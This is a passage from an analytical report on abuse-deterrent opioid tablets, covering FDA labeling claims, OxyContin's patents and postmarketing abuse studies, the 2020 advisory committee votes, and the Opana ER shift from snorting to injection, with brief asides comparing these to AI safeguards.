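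Injection trials are further removed from real use, because volunteers receive a prepared solution instead of the dissolved tablet. For Embeda, researchers gave 28 recreational users morphine alone and morphine with naltrexone. Median liking was 86 for morphine alone and 34 for the combination, on a scale where 0 meant no liking. The researchers had assumed that crushing Embeda would release all of both drugs, so the result wouldn't apply if a user extracted the morphine but left most of the naltrexone behind. The FDA said it wouldn't be known whether the trial predicted less abuse by injection until there were data from after the product's release.

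The most important omission is choice. Volunteers rate what researchers give them, and they can't go home and try another method or buy a different drug. Snorted RoxyBond scored 62.2 for willingness to take it again, and the reformulated OxyContin scored 64.0. Both are above the neutral 50, so the volunteers were on average still inclined to take the deterrent product again. Whether they would do so if they could easily get a conventional tablet or heroin is a different question, and the score can't answer it. (A trial of how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task would have the same gap if it allowed them only one model and a fixed amount of time.)

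### From liking scores to abuse in the community

In its 2015 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that researchers did not know how to convert a liking score into a change in real abuse. Its list of research needs includes the quantitative link between drug-liking results and abuse of the same products in the community, as well as the link between blood levels and drug-liking results, so neither link had been reliably quantified. The agency said it had only limited data comparing trial results before approval with abuse afterward.

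Inspirion tried to estimate how much RoxyBond would reduce non-medical use. The *RoxyBond Briefing Document* cites a 2015 analysis by White and colleagues, who compared drug-liking trials of oxycodone products with national survey data on non-medical use. They estimated that when an extended-release deterrent tablet lowered overall drug liking by 5 points, non-medical use would fall by about 10 percent. Snorted RoxyBond scored 17 points lower than the conventional tablet on overall liking, which people rate by looking back on the whole experience, so Inspirion calculated a fall of 34 percent.

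This forecast is very shaky. Inspirion pointed out that the model covered extended-release products, while RoxyBond is immediate-release, and that it didn't distinguish between routes of abuse. The second problem is serious because the 17 points apply only to snorting. People who swallowed RoxyBond whole gave it an overall score of 78, close to the 81 for the snorted conventional tablet. Even if the forecast were right about RoxyBond, it would leave out people who switched from RoxyBond to something else.

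Inspirion also argued that RoxyBond had cut the feeling of being high by 28 points, about three times the 8 to 10 points that another group of researchers considered meaningful. But the average scores printed in the document are 64 and 81, a difference of only 17 points. Either figure would exceed the threshold, but neither can be used to predict how many people would stop snorting the tablet.

Webster and colleagues are more optimistic, and think that trials of deterrent tablets appear to predict less abuse in the real world. They cite falls in OxyContin abuse of 30 to 85 percent after the new tablet's release. If the new tablet did cause falls of that size, its liking scores predicted them poorly, since more than two-fifths of the volunteers had liked it just as much as the original. One product is also too few to establish a general relationship. The FDA requires every company with an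 abuse-deterrent label to study abuse, overdose and death after the tablet goes on sale.

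## What a label may claim, and how claims are read

A company wants to describe its tablet's protection against abuse from the day the tablet goes on sale, but it cannot study abuse in the community before then. The description goes in the abuse section of the label, which is the prescribing information that the FDA approves for doctors. The company proposes the wording, and the FDA decides whether the data support it.

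### Predictions and findings

With only laboratory and trial data, a label may predict that a tablet's properties are "expected to" deter abuse by particular routes. The FDA's 2015 guidance wants the company to add that abuse is still possible and that studies done before approval may not fully predict what happens afterward. To state that abuse actually fell, the company also needs formal studies from after the product's release, along with supporting information such as the drug's street price. The guidance gives sample wording for several cases:

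| Evidence | What the label may state | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests show that nobody can crush the tablet and dissolve it in a small, injectable volume | Expected to deter injection | People can still abuse it by mouth or nose |
| Laboratory and blood-level tests show that slow release survives crushing and dissolving | Expected to deter oral abuse, snorting and injection | People can still swallow the intact tablet |
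| Blood-level and drug-liking trials show that crushing releases an antagonist and people like the drug less | Expected to deter oral abuse, snorting and injection | Abuse by all these routes is still possible |
| Studies after release, added to the earlier evidence, show less abuse | Abuse fell in the community, apparently because of the formulation | Snorting and injection are still possible, and nothing deters swallowing intact tablets |

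(An AI developer who describes a safeguard on the day a model comes out can only make the first kind of claim, a prediction.)

The word "oral" is easy to misread. The prediction in the second row covers people who chew the tablet or crush it before swallowing, but not people who swallow several whole tablets. A reader who missed this caveat would greatly overestimate what the tablet does.

"Expected to" also doesn't indicate the size of the effect. The RoxyBond and OxyContin labels both predict less snorting, but the share of volunteers who liked the deterrent tablet as much as the conventional one was about three times as high in OxyContin's trial. The summary sentence is nearly the same on both labels, though a careful doctor could see the difference in the trial results printed there.

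Whether a tablet gets a deterrence claim depends partly on what is already on sale. If the tablet is easier to manipulate than an approved deterrent version of the same opioid, the FDA may refuse any deterrence wording on its label, even if it is much harder to crush than a conventional tablet. The level of protection needed to earn a claim can therefore change, and a design that earned one in 2013 might not earn one against later competitors.

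The FDA may revise a claim if users overcome the technology, if later studies fail to confirm that abuse fell, or if users shift to a more dangerous route such as injection. The guidance sets no deadline for any of this.

The FDA refused a deterrence claim for the reformulated Opana ER. In February 2018 it approved Apadaz, which combines acetaminophen with a prodrug of hydrocodone. The prodrug didn't deter abuse by any route in the company's studies, and the FDA put that failure on the label. The agency explained in its 2018 briefing that prescribers need to know when a product designed to deter abuse has failed its tests. This seems a good policy, because a doctor who reads only that a drug is a prodrug might assume that it is harder to abuse.

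### OxyContin in April 2013

The FDA approved the reformulated OxyContin in April 2010 without a deterrence claim. It required no new clinical trials because the new tablet delivered oxycodone to the blood about as well as the original. The last volunteer in the snorting trial finished three days after the approval. Purdue applied for deterrence wording in September 2012 and received it on April 16, 2013.

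The new label said the tablet's properties were expected to make injection difficult and reduce snorting. By then the FDA also had early data on abuse in the community. Citeline's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*, a trade press report from the time, noted that the label included only the laboratory and drug-liking results. In its notice on generic copies that month, the FDA concluded that the community data "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in abuse by routes other than swallowing.

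That notice had larger commercial consequences than the label. A generic drug maker can get approval without repeating the original clinical trials if it copies a drug on the FDA's list. If a company has stopped selling a drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness, the FDA removes it from the list and nobody can copy it. Three petitions in 2010 and 2011 had asked the agency to decide whether this applied to the original OxyContin. *FDA Says it Won't Approve Any Non-Abuse Resistant Oxycontin* (Gaffney, 2013) reported that Purdue wanted the FDA to block the copies.

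On the day the new label came out, the FDA ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original tablet for safety reasons, so the agency would accept no applications to copy it. A patent on the original expired the same day, according to Citeline's *Patent Expiration May Not Help OxyContin Generics*.

The FDA reasoned that the two tablets had the same therapeutic benefits, but the original was easier to abuse by some routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The decision is defensible even with weak evidence, because if two tablets treat pain equally well, a modest expectation of less abuse is enough to prefer one of them. But the decision isn't evidence that the new tablet had reduced abuse, and it protected Purdue from cheap copies of the original while the FDA still considered the evidence unconfirmed.

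### Exclusivity and patents

A deterrence claim can earn a company three years of legal exclusivity. US law grants this for a change to a product or its label if the change depended on a new clinical trial that the company ran or sponsored. Trials that only compare how much drug reaches the blood don't count. During the three years, the FDA generally can't approve the same change for a competitor that relies on the company's work.

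The FDA's exclusivity board found that OxyContin's snorting trial qualified for exclusivity because no other data could have supported the snorting claim. But the FDA had approved the tablet itself before the trial ended and without relying on it, so the board limited the exclusivity to the label's information about snorting and excluded the tablet's design. The exclusivity expired on April 16, 2016.

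Even such narrow exclusivity can make labels harder to compare. When the FDA approved Arymo ER in January 2017, it had data showing that the tablet could be expected to reduce snorting. Exclusivity for a rival morphine tablet, MorphaBond ER, kept that information off Arymo's label until the exclusivity expired. A doctor comparing the two labels before then could easily have mistaken this legal omission for a lack of protection against snorting.

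Patents can last much longer than exclusivity, and Purdue fought over them for 15 years. It began suing generic drug makers in 2011. Managed Healthcare Executive (2013) reported that an April 2013 settlement of one dispute let Actavis sell limited quantities of a generic version of the reformulated tablet from as early as 2014. The law firm Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit Affirms Invalidation of Purdue Pharma's OxyContin Patents* (2016) describes a three-week trial in other cases, after which the judge ruled every patent claim at issue invalid. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the ruling.

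In December 2024, the Federal Circuit also ruled against Purdue on patents covering the abuse-deterrent design, finding the design obvious in light of earlier inventions. A patent owner can try to rebut such a finding with evidence that the invention met a long-felt need or sold well because of what was new about it. Purdue Pharma therefore argued in its *Petition For Certiorari* (2025) to the Supreme Court that the new formulation "averted the impending collapse of OxyContin sales". The Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Spurns Purdue Petition to Revive OxyContin Patent* (2025).

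Purdue made the argument to save a patent, so it isn't neutral evidence about sales, but it does show how much the company valued the new design. Purdue had a strong financial interest in getting doctors and regulators to believe in the design, which is a good reason to want independent evidence that it worked.

On June 8, 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that another patent was invalid, rejecting an appeal by Knoa Pharma, formerly Purdue. Accord Healthcare wanted to sell a generic OxyContin and accepted that its tablet would infringe the patent, but argued that the patent was invalid. The patent covered tablets that contained oxycodone and the polymer polyethylene oxide and were hardened with heat in a coating pan. An earlier document by the inventor Bartholomäus had described hardening similar tablets with heat, but in a heated press that was difficult to use for large-scale production.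 Accord's expert testified that coating pans were common factory equipment, and that a manufacturer could use the same pan to harden the tablets and then coat them. The trial judge found this convincing, and the Federal Circuit saw no clear error.

Knoa also argued that abuse-deterrent oxycodone tablets were a long-felt need. The courts answered that Bartholomäus had already met that need. On appeal, Knoa argued instead that the need was for tablets that could be mass-produced, but the Federal Circuit ruled that Knoa had raised this argument too late. The court added that the patent claim covered a tablet, not a manufacturing process.

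### What prescribers think the term means

Many doctors have taken "abuse-deterrent" to mean less addictive than conventional formulations, which the labels never claimed. In a 2014 survey of American physicians, 46 percent made this mistake. A third of the physicians did not know that swallowing pills whole was the most common route of abuse. Someone who thinks most abusers crush their tablets will overestimate how much abuse a hard tablet can prevent.

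Knowledge was still poor five years later. A national survey of 2,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in late 2019 included five questions about abuse-deterrent formulations. The share of correct answers ranged from 9 percent on the hardest question to 55 percent on the easiest. In a survey of Kentucky physicians that autumn, eight in ten respondents were familiar with the formulations, yet a quarter believed that they prevented abuse by every route and about a third were unsure. Each survey had a response rate below 10 percent, so the percentages are rough. But the respondents were probably more interested in opioids than their colleagues, so prescribers in general may know even less.

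In its 2018 briefing, the FDA stated in bold type that abuse-deterrent opioids are neither abuse-proof nor less addictive. A patient who takes the tablets as prescribed receives the same opioid as before and can become addicted without crushing them.

A doctor who mistakenly believes a tablet is less addictive might prescribe it more freely, though the surveys don't establish that this happened. In Kentucky, doctors rarely prescribed the tablets because they resisted tampering, and doctors who did choose them were thinking more about relatives stealing the drug, or about society in general, than about the patient in front of them. The mistaken belief could still affect how closely a doctor watches a patient afterward.

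A narrower name, such as "crush-resistant", might help. It describes a physical property that a laboratory can demonstrate, whereas "abuse-deterrent" describes an effect on people's behavior, which the evidence before approval can't confirm. It would also be harder to confuse with "less addictive". But it wouldn't fit every product. Embeda, for example, relies on its antagonist and isn't meant to resist crushing. Doctors also couldn't tell from the name whether a gel makes the drug hard to inject. Separate names for separate mechanisms would be more accurate, though doctors would have more terms to learn.

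The FDA's policy page on these products states that any claim must be truthful, not misleading and supported by sound science, and that without sufficient science "there can be no claim of abuse deterrence". This protects doctors from companies that exaggerate their results, but it does less for doctors who see an accurate claim and misunderstand the name, as many evidently have. The page also lists evaluating the terminology among the agency's plans, as did the March 2021 version, but the name has not changed.

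In its 2015 list of research needs, the FDA included an idea that may be better, a simple graph or chart showing prescribers how much a product affects each route of abuse. A chart for OxyContin could show some protection against snorting and injection but none against swallowing whole tablets. That would correct the most important misunderstanding, whatever name is used.

### The products that remain

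By the end of 2018, the FDA had approved ten opioids with labels that described abuse-deterrent properties. Several of them did not last long.

| Product | Opioid | Approved | Abuse the label predicted less of | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeda | Morphine | 2009 | Chewing or crushing, snorting | Discontinued in 2019 |
| OxyContin (reformulated) | Oxycodone | 2010 | Snorting, injection | Current label dates from May 2026 |
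| Targiniq ER | Oxycodone | 2014 | Snorting, injection | Discontinued by November 2018 |
| Hysingla ER | Hydrocodone | 2014 | Chewing, snorting, injection | On the FDA's list in March 2021 |
| MorphaBond ER | Morphine | 2015 | Snorting, injection | Off the list by March 2021 |
| Xtampza ER | Oxycodone | 2016 | Snorting, injection | Company safety information dates from December 2025 |
| Troxyca ER | Oxycodone | 2016 | Chewing or crushing, snorting | Approval withdrawn by November 2018 |
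| Arymo ER | Morphine | 2017 | Snorting, injection | Discontinued by November 2018 |
| Vantrela ER | Hydrocodone | 2017 | Oral abuse, snorting, injection | Approval withdrawn by November 2018 |
| RoxyBond | Oxycodone (IR) | 2017 | Snorting, injection | New strength approved in October 2024 |

By March 2021, the FDA's list had shrunk to OxyContin, Hysingla ER, Xtampza ER, RoxyBond and a generic copy of Hysingla ER. Patients couldn't necessarily get a drug just because it was listed. In February 2021, only extended-release deterrent products were available in the United States, which excluded RoxyBond. The FDA has since approved a 10-milligram version of RoxyBond, in 2024, according to AJMC (2024), a managed-care publication. Collegium (2025), the maker of Xtampza ER, was still issuing safety information for the drug in December 2025.

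Abuse-deterrent products made up about 2 percent of opioid painkiller prescriptions in the United States in 2019. Nearly all of them were extended-release, and extended-release opioids of every kind made up only 9 percent of prescriptions, so converting all of them to deterrent forms would still have left more than nine in ten prescriptions unchanged. Deterrent products also generally cost more, and whether a patient gets one depends heavily on insurance. The FDA still hopes that most or all opioids will eventually come in forms that are harder to abuse, and it continues to encourage companies to develop them.

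None of the ten labels in the FDA's 2018 summary claimed more than an expected reduction in abuse. OxyContin's label still doesn't, although the reformulated drug has been on sale for 16 years. The May 2026 version of that label, from Knoa Pharma, repeats the 2013 wording on snorting and injection almost exactly.

OxyContin's label also includes other evidence gathered after approval. The FDA required opioid makers to add estimates of the risks of long-term use, and the label now reports that about 1 to 6 percent of patients in one study of long-term opioid treatment became newly addicted within a year. It also lists choking, gagging and tablets stuck in the throat, which may happen because the tablet swells and forms a gel when wet. The gelling that makes the tablet harder to inject may therefore create a new risk for some patients.

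By October 2020, Purdue had completed its studies of whether the reformulation reduced abuse, and outside advisers had voted on the results. *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* (Sandburg, 2020) reported that the FDA still had to decide how to convey them. More than five years later, the label still refers to epidemiological data that may provide further information "when available".

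## Tracking abuse after release: the OxyContin studies

Under the FDA's 2015 guidance, Category 4 studies aim to determine whether a tablet already on sale meaningfully reduces abuse, misuse, addiction, overdose and death. OxyContin was unusually well suited to such a study because Purdue switched the whole country to a new tablet within months. By December 2010, the new tablet accounted for 91 percent of prescriptions for brand-name extended-release oxycodone, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), the published version of one of the studies the FDA required. Even so, the agency's advisers did not vote on the results until 2020, and they found no convincing evidence that overall abuse or overdoses had fallen.

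### What researchers compare

The FDA's *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017), a paper for a public workshop, asks whether the risk of abuse is lower than it would have been without the new tablet. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Purdue had kept selling the old OxyContin after 2010, so researchers look at similar opioids that didn't change and assume that OxyContin would have followed the same trend. They have to choose these comparators in advance, because anyone who chose after seeing the results could probably find a drug that made the new tablet look effective.

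Most of these studies compare population totals and don't follow individuals. If reports of snorting fall by half, some of the people no longer counted may have quit. Others may have started swallowing the tablets, switched to heroin or stopped going to the clinics that supply the data.

The FDA accepts police records, street prices and online forums only as supporting evidence of abuse. The number of police cases depends on how hard the police look, and nobody can check an anonymous report of what someone paid for a tablet.

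### Abuse per person and abuse per tablet

Researchers can measure abuse per person in the study or per tablet that pharmacies dispense. Suppose a network of clinics assesses 10,000 people a year. In the first year, 500 of them report abusing a drug, and local pharmacies dispense a million tablets of it. Two years later, 300 out of 10,000 report abusing it, and pharmacies dispense 600,000 tablets. Abuse per person has fallen by 40 percent, but abuse per tablet is still five reports for every 10,000 tablets.

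Which rate better measures the new design's effect depends on why pharmacies dispensed fewer tablets. If the police had closed clinics that sold prescriptions to anyone who paid, the fall in dispensing would not be due to the design, and the per-tablet rate would correctly show no effect. But if people who crushed the tablets had stopped asking doctors for them because of the design, the fall would be part of its effect, and dividing by tablets would hide it. The FDA recognizes both possibilities and considers the per-tablet rate critical. It generally prefers counting tablets to counting prescriptions, because every tablet is an opportunity for abuse and the number in a prescription varies. A company that monitors misuse of an AI model can similarly choose to measure it per user or per request.

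### Allowing for the general trend

Suppose abuse of the new product falls by 52 percent while abuse of a comparator falls by 20 percent. The product is at 48 percent of its old level and the comparator is at 80 percent, so the relative fall is

1 − 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.40, or 40 percent.

Without the new design, the product should have dropped to 80 percent of its old level. It dropped to 48 percent, which is 40 percent lower than 80. Subtracting 20 from 52 would wrongly give 32.

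If the comparator had risen by 20 percent instead, the same formula would give a relative fall of 60 percent. That figure would be misleading if the comparator rose because people switched to it from the new product, since the formula would count their switching as extra evidence of success.

### The four required studies

Purdue submitted four studies. The Hospitalist (2020), a medical news outlet, reported their sizes and main results. Sidney Wolfe's (2020) testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, reproduced the FDA staff's conclusion on each study.

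| Source of data | Size | Largest reported fall | FDA staff's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments for substance use treatment | 66,897 assessments | 52%, snorting and injecting | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
| Calls to poison centers | 308,465 calls | 28%, calls about intentional exposure | No robust evidence that the new tablet caused the fall |
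| People entering treatment programs | 63,528 people | 27%, abuse by any route | Mixed results, not compelling |
| Insurance claims | 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 on comparators | No overall effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

The treatment assessments provided the best evidence for the new tablet. People answered a computer questionnaire about which drugs they had abused in the past 30 days and how they had taken them. The researchers compared the two years before the change with the four years from January 2011 to December 2014, leaving out the six months in between.

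In the published paper, the 52 percent figure is OxyContin's own fall, before any comparison, although The Hospitalist presented it as a fall relative to the comparators. The researchers fitted one trend line to the period before the change and another to the period after it, and 52.1 percent is the drop from the end of the first line to the start of the second. Averaged over the whole of each period, non-oral abuse per assessment fell by 30.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 9.5 to 46.9 percent). Adjusted for the number of tablets dispensed, the immediate drop was 32.2 percent and the average fall was 29.3 percent. Three of the four estimates are therefore close to 30 percent, well below the 52 percent that made the headlines.

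The paper's raw counts also allow a rough comparison with other opioids. Reports rose for every drug because the later period was twice as long and included many more assessments. The counts for all the drugs come from the same assessments, so dividing OxyContin's increase by another opioid's cancels out the growth in assessments.

| Opioid | Non-oral abuse reports before | Reports after | Increase | OxyContin's relative fall |
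|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | 989 | 2,866 | 2.9 times | – |
| Morphine, ER | 90 | 641 | 7.1 times | 59% |
| Hydrocodone, IR | 820 | 4,009 | 4.9 times | 41% |
| Other strong opioids, including oxycodone IR | 1,924 | 6,101 | 3.2 times | 9% |

The estimated drop in non-oral abuse after the new tablet's release ranges from more than half to almost nothing, depending on the comparator. The morphine comparison is the least reliable because it rests on only 90 early reports. These are also crude figures, without the paper's statistical adjustments. Abuse of the "other strong opioids" rose per tablet dispensed, so OxyContin would look much better against them on that measure. The researchers found that abuse of OxyContin fell earlier and further than abuse of any of the other drugs. The new tablet probably did reduce snorting and injecting, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

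Only an unknown and probably small share of overdoses lead to a poison center call, and someone who dies quickly and alone can't call. The FDA warned that poison center data may therefore miss the drugs most likely to kill. The study of people entering treatment programs had no information on the route of abuse, so it couldn't test whether the new tablet had changed that route, which was the one thing it was supposed to change.

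*An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin Reformulation* (Beachler, Hall and colleagues, 2022) linked insurance claims from three databases to national death records and counted overdoses from July 2008 to September 2015. It compared OxyContin with extended-release morphine, fentanyl patches and methadone. For each comparator, the researchers divided the change in its overdose rate by the change in OxyContin's. A ratio of 1 means that both rates changed equally, and a higher ratio favors OxyContin. The ratios ranged from 0.90 to 1.05 for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and from 1.10 to 1.22 for patients with commercial insurance. The researchers concluded that the reformulation had no detectable overall effect.

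The new tablet may still have prevented some overdoses. The study covered only patients with prescriptions, and many people who abuse OxyContin get it from someone else. Insurance claims would not have shown whether the new tablet saved the lives of people who bought it on the street.

### The votes in September 2020

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on September 10 and 11, 2020. The members voted on whether the new tablet had meaningfully reduced three things, compared with the original:

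- Non-oral abuse of OxyContin: 20 voted yes and 7 voted no, with 1 abstention.
- Overall abuse of OxyContin: 2 voted yes and 26 voted no.
- Opioid overdoses: 1 voted yes and 26 voted no, with 1 abstention.

Non-oral abuse can fall while overall abuse stays the same. Suppose 100 people abuse the old tablet, and 40 snort or inject it while 60 swallow it. If 20 of the 40 switch to swallowing the new tablet, non-oral abuse halves, but 100 people are still abusing OxyContin. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. Edney (2020), in *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later*, reported that oral abuse rose slightly in the studies.

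Support in the vote on non-oral abuse was also weaker than it looks. Most members who voted yes relied on the treatment assessments, and few thought the evidence was better than moderate. Sonia Hernandez-Diaz, the Harvard epidemiologist who chaired the meeting, noted that part of the fall in abuse might reflect the general decline in opioid use.

The studies reached the committees mainly through people working with Purdue. According to the FDA's agenda, *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), Alexander Walker, one of Beachler's co-authors, presented all four studies during Purdue's session. Richard Dart also spoke in that session. He directed the RADARS System, the surveillance network behind the poison center and treatment program studies. The FDA's own epidemiologists then provided an important check by presenting separate reviews, which were much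 more cautious about the same data.

### Purdue's case and Public Citizen's

Purdue argued that the new tablets were harder to crush and dissolve, and called this a "meaningful incremental improvement" (*Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). The company also had data showing that both prescribing and illegal trafficking of OxyContin had fallen. According to the published treatment study, the tablet was never meant to prevent abuse by swallowing or to reduce opioid abuse in general.

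This is a reasonable defense of the design but a weaker argument that the public benefited, because someone who switches from snorting a tablet to swallowing several can still overdose.

On overdoses, Purdue pointed to patients who took OxyContin and no other opioid, for whom the comparison did favor the new tablet. Among commercially insured patients, Beachler and colleagues' ratios rose to between 1.64 and 1.85, meaning overdoses fell by 39 to 46 percent relative to the comparators. For Medicaid patients, the ratios were only 1.06 to 1.30. Edney reported that FDA staff acknowledged the finding but replied that taking OxyContin without any other opioid was uncommon.

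How uncommon it is may depend on the patients. DiPrete, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018*, examined 7,969 privately insured patients who started an abuse-deterrent opioid. About 48 percent had an overlapping prescription for an immediate-release opioid at that point, so roughly half did not. Purdue's subgroup may therefore be larger than the FDA's reply suggests, at least among privately insured patients at the start of treatment. But the subgroup leaves out many of the people who needed protection, and a benefit seen mainly in one subgroup could be due to chance or to differences between the patients.

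Wolfe argued that drug companies encourage advisers to concentrate on patients in pain and pay too little attention to others who might abuse the product. In 2009, before the FDA approved the new OxyContin, its advisers had already warned that the new tablets would not protect people who abused them intact, and they had wanted a study of abuse in the community. Wolfe also doubted that the net effect of the new OxyContin was positive, citing newer research that included economists' work on people switching to heroin.

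Public Citizen was right that the studies had not shown an overall benefit, but it sometimes went further than the evidence. Its 2021 article in the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* was titled "Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval", yet it quotes the FDA's view that there was "fairly compelling" evidence of less non-oral abuse, mainly among people with advanced addiction.

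The FDA's staff took a position between the two. They accepted that snorting and injecting had probably fallen, but concluded that the new OxyContin was "not necessarily safer than other marketed opioid analgesics" with respect to abuse, because people still abused it heavily compared with similar drugs. The new tablet could still be somewhat safer than the old OxyContin, since the staff were comparing it with other products.

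### Why the data were so hard to interpret

Purdue changed the tablet while much else was changing. Authorities were closing "pill mills", where doctors prescribed opioids with little medical justification. States were making more use of databases that track prescriptions, and new treatment centers were opening. Total opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and had fallen 41 percent by 2019. Heroin, and later illicit fentanyl, became easier to get.

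Comparators can correct for these changes only if the changes affected every opioid about equally. A local crackdown on one drug breaks that assumption, as does an insurer restricting one drug but not another. Doctors may also have chosen the new OxyContin for patients they considered likely to abuse opioids, which would make it look worse than it was. Some patients may have avoided it and asked for immediate-release oxycodone, which would make it look better.

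Self-reports create another problem. Green, Griffel and colleagues (2015), in *How did you know you got the right pill?*, noted that people were still reporting abuse of the old OxyContin long after Purdue had replaced it. Some may have found leftover tablets, but others had probably misidentified what they took. In the treatment study, people who reported non-oral abuse had typically abused about six to eight different prescription opioids in the past month, so it would be surprising if they remembered each one accurately. (The researchers counted reports of either the old or the new OxyContin, which avoids one kind of mistake but not confusion with generic oxycodone.)

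If people make the same mistakes on a questionnaire before and after a change, the effect usually looks smaller than it is, but if their mistakes change, the result can be wrong in either direction. The FDA found signs that errors in these data were substantial and depended on factors such as the order in which the questionnaire listed the drugs.

The clinics were not a random sample either, and they joined and left the network over time. If clinics join in a state where OxyContin abuse is common, the national rate can rise even while the rate in every state is falling. To avoid this, the treatment study used only sites that had contributed in every quarter, which left 34 sites in 10 states. A looser rule brought in 175 sites in 23 states and gave generally similar results for OxyContin. The results for the comparators varied more, and any estimate of the relative fall depends on them.

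Overdoses are even harder to study, because they often involve several drugs, and insurance records usually can't show which opioid caused an overdose. Lewis Nelson of Rutgers University, a panel member, told the meeting that the quality of the evidence was "fairly poor" overall.

### How large is a "meaningful" reduction?

Nobody had decided how large a fall in abuse the advisers should look for, which would have been a problem even with perfect data. They discussed what "meaningful" meant but did not agree on a percentage. Sandburg reported that some asked the FDA to clarify the term.

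The FDA had explained in 2017 that it didn't set a number because the importance of a reduction depends on how common abuse of the drug was beforehand, which routes people used, and what other opioids they could get. A 30 percent fall in injection means 3,000 fewer people injecting the drug if 10,000 did so before, but 30 fewer if 100 did. There may be no improvement if those people inject something more dangerous instead.

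This is a good argument against using one threshold for every product, but the FDA could still have chosen one for OxyContin before the results came in. It could have told Purdue, for instance, that non-oral abuse had to fall by at least 25 percent relative to each of two named comparators, both per person and per tablet. Purdue might have objected to the number, but everyone would have known what the studies were testing. Instead, 28 experts voted on a word that each of them could interpret differently. In the drug-liking trials, by contrast, the company has to set its margin in advance.

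### Nine years to the last study

In its April 2010 letter approving the new tablet, the FDA made studies of abuse, addiction, overdose and death a condition of approval. In October 2014, Purdue asked for a label that gave the tablet more credit for deterring abuse, and the agency scheduled a public meeting of its advisers for July 2015 to review the evidence. According to Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, Purdue received the briefing materials that FDA staff had prepared for the advisers in June 2015. It then withdrew its request, and the FDA canceled the meeting.

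Purdue withdrew its application one day before the staff's evaluation was due, according to *Purdue Pulls New OxyContin Application, and Questions Follow* (Fiore, 2015). The company said it wanted to do more analyses. An FDA spokesperson then described the research as voluntary and said the agency had no authority to enforce it. Officials could not explain why the 2010 letter had called it a requirement.

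This was a serious failure of oversight. Five years after approving the tablet, the agency was disowning the condition of that approval, and the company could decide whether the public saw the evidence. Citeline's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reported that advisers reviewing other deterrent opioids kept asking for real-world data.

The FDA issued a new requirement in March 2016, and Purdue submitted the last study in September 2019. The treatment assessments in the published study ended in December 2014 and the insurance data ended in September 2015, so the time needed to observe people's behavior explains only part of the delay. By 2020 it was also too late to collect better information about the old tablet. Jon Zibbell, a public health scientist who voted no on the question about non-oral abuse, regretted that researchers had produced so little despite having years to study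 how abuse changed.

### Studies that follow individual patients

Following individual people can improve on population totals. DiPrete and colleagues matched each patient who started an abuse-deterrent opioid with one who was taking a conventional long-acting opioid and had a similar history of opioid use, then followed them for up to six months. In the first six weeks, the rate of newly diagnosed opioid addiction was 42 percent lower in the abuse-deterrent group. The benefit then disappeared, and the later rate was 30 percent higher in that group, although this difference could easily have been due to chance.

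The study recorded only 18 overdoses, too few to show whether abuse-deterrent opioids changed the overdose rate. The estimated rate was 13 percent lower with these opioids, but the confidence interval ran from 77 percent lower to more than three times as high. A study would need far more patients to measure such a rare event, and it would still miss people who abuse tablets without a prescription.

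Following people for longer creates other problems. In May 2025, the same two FDA committees discussed two large studies of patients on long-term opioid treatment. Neither study tested abuse-deterrent tablets. Public Citizen pointed out that researchers in one of them could trace only 17 percent of the original group for the full five years. Overdoses and deaths appeared to be most common in the first three months. FDA reviewers suggested, among other explanations, that the most vulnerable patients might be harmed early, leaving a lower-risk group. A falling overdose rate in such a study therefore doesn't necessarily mean the drug or the treatment has become safer.

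### What the FDA did with the results

After the 2020 votes, the FDA could have weakened the prediction on OxyContin's label or added the new results, including the lack of a demonstrated effect on overdoses. The agency said it would make a final decision, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, but Brillient's January 2023 history of OxyContin ends with the committees' discussion and mentions no decision. The claim on the label has barely changed.

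The FDA can act faster than this. It announced the label changes on long-term opioid use less than three months after the May 2025 meeting (FDA, 2025). The studies behind those changes also had serious weaknesses, so imperfect data can't be the whole reason for leaving the OxyContin results off the label. The label would be more useful to doctors if it included a short statement that non-oral abuse probably fell, but that studies did not show a fall in overall abuse or overdoses.

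## Opana ER: from snorting to injection

The OxyContin studies mostly counted snorting and injecting together, as non-oral abuse. A combined count can hide a change from snorting to injecting, which is what happened with Opana ER, the extended-release oxymorphone tablet from Endo Pharmaceuticals. After Endo made the tablet hard to crush, snorting fell and a growing share of the people who abused it injected it. This is a route shift, in which users take the same product by another route. It can leave them worse off than if the company had changed nothing.

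### What Endo changed

The FDA approved the original Opana ER in 2006. The tablet had no deterrent design, and people who abused it mostly snorted it. Fields (2017) described what happened next to the FDA's outside advisers in *Regulatory History of Opana ER*. In 2010 Endo applied to sell a new tablet intended to hinder both snorting and injecting. Like the reformulated OxyContin, it contained polyethylene oxide to make it hard and form a gel when wet. The FDA approved the new tablet in December 2011, and it replaced the old one in early 2012.

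Endo had a commercial motive too. Its *Citizen Petition* (2012) asked the FDA to block generic copies of the original tablet on safety grounds, as Purdue wanted for OxyContin. Opana ER brought in $384 million in 2011. According to GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics*, the company estimated that losing the petition could cost it up to $120 million in sales in 2013.

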